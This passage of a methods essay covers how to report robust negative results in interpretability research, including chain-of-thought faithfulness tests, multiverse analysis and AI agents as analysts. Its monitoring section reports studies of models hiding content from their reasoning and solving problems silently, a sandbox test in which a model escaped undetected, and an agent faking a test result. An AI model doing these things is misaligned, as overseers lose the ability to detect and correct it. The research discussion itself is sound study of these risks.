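$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B, but it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With metadata and visual marks it barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, and the flat curves as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

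That interpretation is weak, because the measure can only rise with k, the number of samples. If a model acknowledges the hint in 10% of its samples, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 is about 81%. If it does so in 0.1% of samples, the chance is 1.6%, which looks flat on a graph. The two curves could therefore differ only because acknowledgement is common in one case and rare in the other. A user normally reads one explanation, so even at the 10% rate they usually wouldn't see an acknowledgement.

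The classifier is also a problem here. The judge's labels matched Zaman and Srivastava's own 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the explanations really acknowledged the hint, so labelling every explanation "no" would have matched their labels 84% of the time. The judge would have wrongly reported an acknowledgement in about 11% of the other explanations. Over 16 samples, independent errors at that rate would produce at least one false acknowledgement 83% of the time. The flat curves show that the error rate can't be this high for every kind of hint, but false acknowledgements could explain much of the rise with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint, and the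 results didn't change. That check guards against classifier errors in those two tests but not in this one.

Their best evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect in two. Let x be the plain question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it, and let x_h and c_h be the same with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

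The indirect effect measures how much p changes when the model reads the reasoning it wrote under the influence of the hint, but not the hint itself. Suppose that p is 0.10 when the model reads the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question, and 0.45 when only the reasoning is swapped. The indirect effect is then 35 percentage points, although the swapped text never names the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero in all three small models on every question set. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such reasoning is always made up after the decision. The pattern is not universal, because the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative in one larger model, Qwen3 32B.

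However, an indirect effect doesn't make the explanation a good one. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for B, and that case then leads it to answer B, the reasoning has influenced the answer but still omits the source of the bias. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that some reasoning is unfaithful. They have shown that an omission does not prove the written steps irrelevant, but the omission is still what matters to someone looking for hidden influences.

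### Faithfulness and monitoring

Many safety researchers care less about whether reasoning is a complete explanation than about whether it reveals misbehaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can detect when it does something undesirable. Overseers can use the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

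Reasoning can be unfaithful and still useful for monitoring. If a coding agent writes that it will fake a test result, a monitor can stop it, even if the agent never mentions the line in the prompt that led it to do so. Reasoning could also be faithful about everything it covers but omit the step a monitor needs. A low score on the hint test is therefore weak evidence against monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes monitoring as imperfect but promising, and possibly fragile.

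Newer studies suggest it is fragile. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. One is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Models tested earlier could only do this for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

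In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured the same two abilities at OpenAI. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. They therefore expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning, but call both measures imperfect proxies.

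These proxies measure a model's capabilities, whereas the hint test measures its behaviour when nobody has asked it to hide anything. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The trend is a good reason to expect less from monitoring in future, but it can't be used to estimate how often written reasoning is unfaithful.

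AISI's sandbox test comes closer to measuring monitoring, but its monitor checked only the model's actions, not its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This result too depends on which runs the analyst counts. Repeating the test with a second monitor that also reads the reasoning would show how many more escapes reading it helps to catch.

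## How to report a negative result that survives other analysts' choices

Researchers can test a negative result against other analysts' choices before they publish it, instead of leaving that job to their critics. The work has seven steps:

1. State the claim, including the models, tasks and versions of the method it covers and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Fix the estimand.
3. List the defensible options for every other choice before seeing any results.
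4. Tune the method and the baseline with equal budgets.
5. Run all the specifications, or a sample of them, and test each one against the smallest effect that would matter.
6. Find the choices that change the verdict.
7. Restate the claim as broadly as the results support.

### What to settle before the first run

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a checklist for matching the wording of a claim to the evidence it needs. "X encodes Y" needs an association, and "X causes Y" needs an intervention. This matters for negative claims too, since an SAE feature that detects a concept badly may still steer the model well. The checklist also has a place for the claim's scope, for example "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement", with other languages and larger models explicitly excluded.

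The list of choices should include those that researchers make out of habit. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted multiverse analysis to the fairness of automated decisions and paid special attention to these habits, such as taking the logarithm of income because everyone does. In the dispute over optimizers, the habit that mattered was leaving Adam's ε at its default.

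In their case study, Simson and colleagues predict who has public health insurance from US census data. Nine decisions about data and modelling give 61,440 combinations. Three more decisions concern only the evaluation: whether to compare racial groups separately or as majority and minority, whether to leave out small groups, and which of seven populations to score. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate one finished model. They found that these choices can produce very different fairness scores for the same model, so a developer could make a discriminating model look fair without changing it. A critic could use the same freedom to make a decent method look bad. Scoring a finished model again takes almost no compute, so researchers can vary the evaluation even when they don't have the resources to retrain.

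People who have seen the results will find it hard to list the analysis options impartially. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) addresses this by dividing the work among AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. For each of 324 papers, the agents that prepare the data are not allowed to relate the treatment to any outcome, and an agent fixes the list of specifications before any agent runs an alternative. No agent is allowed to read a published critique of the paper. An interpretability team could divide its work in the same way, but it should let members read critiques, because the options that critics prefer are the ones most worth including.

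### Performance at each tuning budget

"Equal budgets" can mean five trials each or five hundred, and the winner may differ. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score after n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. Suppose a researcher has tried N settings at random, and let P̂(V ≤ v) be the share of them that scored v or less. The best of n random settings scores v or less only if all n do, which has probability P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

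$$\hat{\mathbb E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n - \hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

The calculation uses scores that the researcher already has, so it needs no extra training. As an invented example, take five trials of a new method that scored 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.90, and five of a baseline that scored 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84:

| Trials | New method, by the formula | Baseline, by the formula | New method, without repeats | Baseline, without repeats |
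|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.764 | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.799 | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.832 | 0.842 | 0.835 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.872 | 0.838 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.836 | 0.900 | 0.840 |

According to the formula, the new method loses with up to three trials and wins with four or more. The last two columns average the best score over every set of n different trials. Their values differ from the formula's because the formula can count the same trial more than once, which makes its estimates too low. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) criticized this bias and derived an unbiased estimator. A follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which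 model was better. An unbiased estimate can still vary a lot, as it would here if the single 0.90 was luck. Five trials are too few for either method of estimation to show which model is better.

The outcome of a real comparison can also depend on the computation budget. An earlier study found that fine-tuning ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations, was worse than leaving it fixed. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion with between six hours and a day of computation, but found that fine-tuning was better with ten days.

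A negative result can hold even if the tuning budgets were unequal. If a method loses despite having had more tuning than the baseline, tuning the baseline further won't make the method win, whereas a method that had less tuning may have lost for that reason. A critic who is unsure how to make the budgets equal should therefore err on the side of giving the method more tuning.

Giving each method the same number of trials equalizes effort only roughly. In one comparison, Dodge and colleagues gave a neural network and logistic regression 50 trials each, but an average run took 39 seconds for the network and 1.56 seconds for the regression, on different hardware. Researchers also know good search ranges for popular methods from years of experience, and trial counts don't reflect that advantage. Readers can at least judge the effort if the paper describes it. Of 50 experimental papers from a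 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave the best settings they found, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range they had searched.

### Tuning that could support either conclusion

A budget curve describes one search range, and a different range might reverse it. Cooper and colleagues express this with two symbols. ◇ₜp means that the demon who picks the settings can bring about p within time t, and Bp means that the researcher concludes p. A tuning procedure is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

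$$\neg\big(\Diamond_t Bp \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t B\neg p\big)$$

In words, the demon must not be able to get the researcher to conclude p and also be able to get the researcher to conclude the opposite. Any procedure becomes safe if the researcher adopts a more sceptical rule, B\*:

$$B_*p \;\equiv\; Bp \,\wedge\, \neg\Diamond_t B\neg p$$

The researcher now accepts p only if the results support it and no search within the time limit could have supported the opposite. If the demon can produce B\*p, it cannot also produce B\*¬p, because the first requires B¬p to be out of reach and the second requires it to be within reach.

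Nobody can run every possible search, so Cooper and colleagues give a practical version for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. This is safe if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

where γ limits how much the allowed search distributions can differ. Suppose that no distribution makes any setting more than twice as likely as another distribution does (γ = ln 2), that each group has ten trials, and that a trial takes one unit of time. Protection against a demon with a million trials then takes about 101,000 trials, a tenth as many. Against a demon with only a thousand trials it takes 3,200, which is more than the demon has. The guarantee becomes a bargain only at large scale, and its cost rises steeply with K.

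Cooper and colleagues relaxed the idea when they applied it to the optimizer dispute. They ran 200 trials per optimizer, drew 11 of the results 10,000 times, and recorded which conclusion most of the results in each draw supported. In 78.8% of the draws, the conclusion was that SGD does not outperform Adam. An analyst who requires 75% agreement would accept this, but one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The required level of agreement is another analyst choice, so it belongs in the plan.

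Publishing the code does not solve this problem, because anyone who reruns it repeats the same choice of search range. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the framework, says that avoiding this kind of deception is as important as reproducibility.

### Finding the choices that matter in a large multiverse

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, run a sample of specifications and estimate the rest. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried specification and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They then run the specifications that would most reduce total uncertainty, and repeat. Ordinary tuning looks for the best score instead, so it leaves most of the multiverse unexplored.

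Bell and colleagues also reran the comparison of SGD with momentum and Adam, using 96 combinations of learning rate and ε. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in which optimizer won, and ε explained almost none. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who had closed the gap between the optimizers in the same experiment by tuning ε along with momentum. The search range probably explains the conflict. Bell and colleagues tried no ε above 10⁻⁴, whereas some of the best values that Choi and colleagues found were far larger, and Cooper and colleagues ended up searching between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Bell and colleagues also gave both optimizers the same learning rate in each comparison. The same rate produces very different steps in the two optimizers, so it was bound to affect which one won. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a more extensive search might show some benefit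 from tuning ε.

If a researcher has run every specification, no statistical model is necessary. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, introduce a framework called DECIDE that measures importance directly from the results. To assess decision i, the analyst takes specifications that are identical except for that decision and measures the spread of their results. The total importance summarizes these spreads:

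$$\text{total}(i) = \Lambda_{b}\Big(\Phi\big(\{f(j,b)\}_{j}\big)\Big)$$

Here f is the result, j runs over the options for decision i, and b is a combination of all the other choices. Φ is a measure of spread, such as the variance or the range, and Λ is a summary, such as the mean or the maximum. If the analyst instead averages over b first and then measures the spread, they get the main effect, which leaves out interactions with other decisions.

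The difference matters when choices interact. In a made-up multiverse of three yes-or-no decisions, changing either of the first two always shifts accuracy by five points, in a direction that depends on the other. Changing the third always shifts accuracy by four points in the same direction. A simple regression gives the first two decisions zero importance because their effects cancel out on average, whereas DECIDE correctly ranks them above the third. Regressions can also fit real multiverses poorly; one explained only about half of the variation in the hurricane-names results.

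DECIDE also works for groups of decisions, so it suits Mahale's circuits, where the ablation method and the kind of corrupted prompt affect circuit size mainly in combination. For a negative result, f can be the verdict, coded as 1 for "no worthwhile gain" and 0 otherwise. If Φ is the range and Λ is the mean, a decision's total importance is the share of backgrounds in which changing that decision alone changes the verdict.

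### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new probe detects sycophantic answers better than a linear probe in one language model. The numbers in this example are invented. The estimand is the mean difference in AUROC (new minus linear) on answers to new questions, and the smallest difference that would matter is 0.02. Before training anything, the team lists three choices: 50, 500 or 5,000 labelled training examples; a middle or late layer; and whether to keep or drop ambiguous test answers, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. Each probe gets 50 tuning trials for each combination of layer and training set, followed by 20 paired runs.

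| Training examples | Middle layer, keep | Middle layer, drop | Late layer, keep | Late layer, drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.045 | +0.050 | +0.055 | +0.050 | Worthwhile gain |
| 500 | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.000 | No worthwhile gain |
| 5,000 | −0.020 | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.010 | No worthwhile gain |

The standard error of each difference is 0.008, so the 90% intervals extend 0.014 in each direction. The team records "no worthwhile gain" if the whole interval lies below 0.02, "worthwhile gain" if it lies above 0.02, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Changing the number of examples changes the verdict in all four backgrounds and shifts the difference by 0.065 on average. Changing the layer or the treatment of ambiguous answers never changes the verdict and shifts the difference by 0.005 on average.

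A bad conclusion would be:

> The new probe does not help. Across twelve specifications, it improved AUROC by only 0.010 on average, less than the smallest difference that matters, and it showed no worthwhile gain in two-thirds of them.

Both figures are correct, but they depend on which training sizes the team happened to list. The average also describes no situation that a user would face. A better conclusion would be:

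> With 500 or 5,000 labelled examples, the new probe did not beat an equally tuned linear probe by 0.02 or more at detecting sycophancy in this model. This held at both layers, with or without ambiguous answers. With 50 examples, the new probe was better by about 0.05, so its advantage falls below 0.02 somewhere between 50 and 500 examples. Other models and concepts remain untested.

The claim of no worthwhile gain covers eight specifications, and all eight had to pass. If the true gain were 0.02 or more in even one of them, that specification would pass at most 5% of the time, so all eight would pass at most 5% of the time. However, the team decided to leave out the smallest training set after seeing the results. To allow for this, it can treat each training size as a separate claim and divide the 5% among the three. The intervals then extend 0.018 in each direction, and the highest upper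 limit is about 0.018, just under 0.02.

The full table belongs in the report next to the conclusion. In an experiment with 48 people, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (*Agentic Path Maps*, 2026) found that people relied too much on a single AI-written analysis with an extreme result. Readers who also saw alternative analyses relied on it less. People rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves.

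### AI agents as analysts

A team's own list of analysis options will miss some that other people would choose, and recruiting dozens of other teams is rarely practical. AI agents are a cheap substitute. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about financial markets, with two rounds of revision, for $1,558. The human study they imitated took 164 teams about 27 person-years.

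In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, giving every agent the same estimand. The datasets covered football referees' red cards, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and passed 67% of them. Results still differed among the analyses that passed, and in the election data even the direction of the effect varied.

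The agents' instructions also affected the results. Each agent got one of five personas, whose instructions ranged from saying that the hypothesis was implausible to encouraging a search for a significant result. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. The audit reduced this gap but did not remove it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

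Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to shift an agent's estimates. They gave agents either pro- or anti-immigration views, told all of them to analyze the data rigorously, and compared them with 42 human teams that had studied the same question about immigration and support for welfare. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration groups differed by 0.028 for humans and 0.020 for agents. Some of the difference remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

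Each agent ran ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. In the first round, agents with opposite views got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. This extra room to search may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, though the models and prompts also differed. Reviewing the final reports would not have exposed the bias. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of reports from all four of the study's topics, and in 31 of 40 sampled reports, most human reviewers found none.

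Someone who asks an agent to "confirm that SAEs don't work" could get a competent report supporting that claim, and a defender of SAEs could get an equally competent report supporting the opposite. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code. A log of every specification the agent tried is at least as important, because the reported result is selected from those specifications.

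Miao and colleagues use such logs to judge how unusual a reported result is. If Π is a distribution of acceptable analyses and T is the result of an analysis drawn from it, the "m-value" of a reported result t₀ is

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}$$

A low m-value means that few of the agents' analyses gave a result that extreme. Building Π for the immigration question cost about $100. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the human analyses and for 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that about a fifth of the human specifications used methods the agents never tried.

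The m-value also depends on the mix of agents that supply the distribution Π. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), one such distribution gives equal weight to agents with the original request, agents that learned the research team wanted less immigration, and agents that learned the team was nonpartisan. A high m-value does not support a null result, because it only shows that the agents' analyses often gave similar results, possibly for the same bad reason.

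Agents tend to choose similar analyses. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the period-to-period changes that are common among human researchers. One Claude model measured market efficiency by autocorrelation 87% of the time, and another always used variance ratios. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) also reports that agents disagree about as much as human teams but try fewer kinds of analysis. Using models from several companies should add variety, although the models may share training data.

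The agents must also work separately. When Gao and Xiao showed them the five highest-rated reports, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99% for the measures on which agents converged, and 62 of the 87 agents using autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, so the agreement came from imitation. One run of one agent is also not enough. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, repeated identical requests and got different estimates even with the models' sampling randomness set to zero. Most runs showed no significant relationship, but the estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign.

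### A many-analysts study of an interpretability method

Apparently nobody has yet published a many-analysts study, with humans or AI agents, that tests whether an interpretability method works. Mahale's multiverse of circuits comes closest, but one researcher chose all its options from one software package. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* used several language models to classify the wording of published interpretability claims, but not to reanalyze any data. In the main annotation, 53.5% of the claims went beyond their evidence, while the same model with a fixed prompt gave 41.9%.

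Such a study looks feasible. The organizers could publish a model's stored activations, labelled prompts and several trained SAEs, and ask each analyst whether SAE features improve on a linear probe by a stated margin. Training probes on stored activations takes little compute. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, a hundred agents would cost less than $200, plus computing time. The organizers should give some agents a sceptical persona and others a favourable one, and report the gap between the two groups' results. They should also recruit some human teams to find out what the agents overlook.

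### What the procedure can miss

The most obvious objection is the amount of compute required. The invented example needs 240 final training runs. Varying the treatment of ambiguous answers adds none, because it only requires rescoring. Running all 240 takes little compute for probes but a lot for SAEs. A team without enough compute for every run can vary the evaluation fully and sample the choices that require the most compute, and its conclusion should name the choices it did not vary.

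Weak specifications can make a null result look robust, and AI agents can easily produce many of them. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), experts examined five alternative analyses that an AI system had flagged as potentially important. Two substantially changed the conclusion, but the experts considered them probably less defensible than the original analysis. The other three only slightly qualified the original findings. A human therefore needs to check each analytic option before the run, and assess the method and the baseline separately. Using several analysts still helps, because 41 of the 55 findings flagged in the full study were identified by only one analyst.

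A stable result can also give false reassurance if the range of options is too narrow. For example, a reader who saw only the multiverse in Bell and colleagues' ε experiment would conclude that ε doesn't matter. Extending the range until performance gets worse, as Cooper and colleagues did, is a good safeguard for numerical settings, but it doesn't help with options that nobody thought of.

Some flaws affect every specification equally. If the labels are wrong or the shared code has a bug, all twelve results in the example could agree and be wrong. In Mahale's study, one library error was easy to notice because it made every affected specification crash, but a silent error would have been harder to notice.

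Controls with a known answer can catch some of these flaws. For a negative result, the team should run the same code on a case where the method ought to succeed, such as a small network with a planted feature. If the method fails there too, the team can't tell whether the method or the experiment is at fault. Makou and colleagues included a control like this in their null result about circuits. Claims of success need the opposite control, data without a real effect. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues perturbed the inputs of AI analysts to see whether the analysts could reliably tell signal from noise. They found that a positive conclusion was not well supported in 6 of 11 real datasets.

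### Preregistration and joint studies

Preregistration lets readers see which options the team listed before it knew the results, and it prevents the team from moving the margin or quietly dropping a specification. But it does not prevent null hacking.

A joint study by critics and defenders addresses that weakness. Each side proposes the specifications it considers fairest, tunes the method it prefers, and can object to the other side's specifications before anyone runs them. The two sides then agree in writing on the margin and on what each will concede after each possible outcome. If they can't agree on whether a specification is defensible, they can run it separately and report it as disputed.

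Joint studies might have shortened several of the disputes described earlier. A critic who had checked the River Crossing puzzles in advance could have pointed out that some had no solution. Jain and Wallace might have learned before publication that Wiegreffe and Pinter did not require an explanation to be unique, and the two pairs could have tested each question separately. But joint studies take longer, and two sides that share an assumption will not test it. A reviewer with no stake in the outcome could look for shared assumptions before the study begins.
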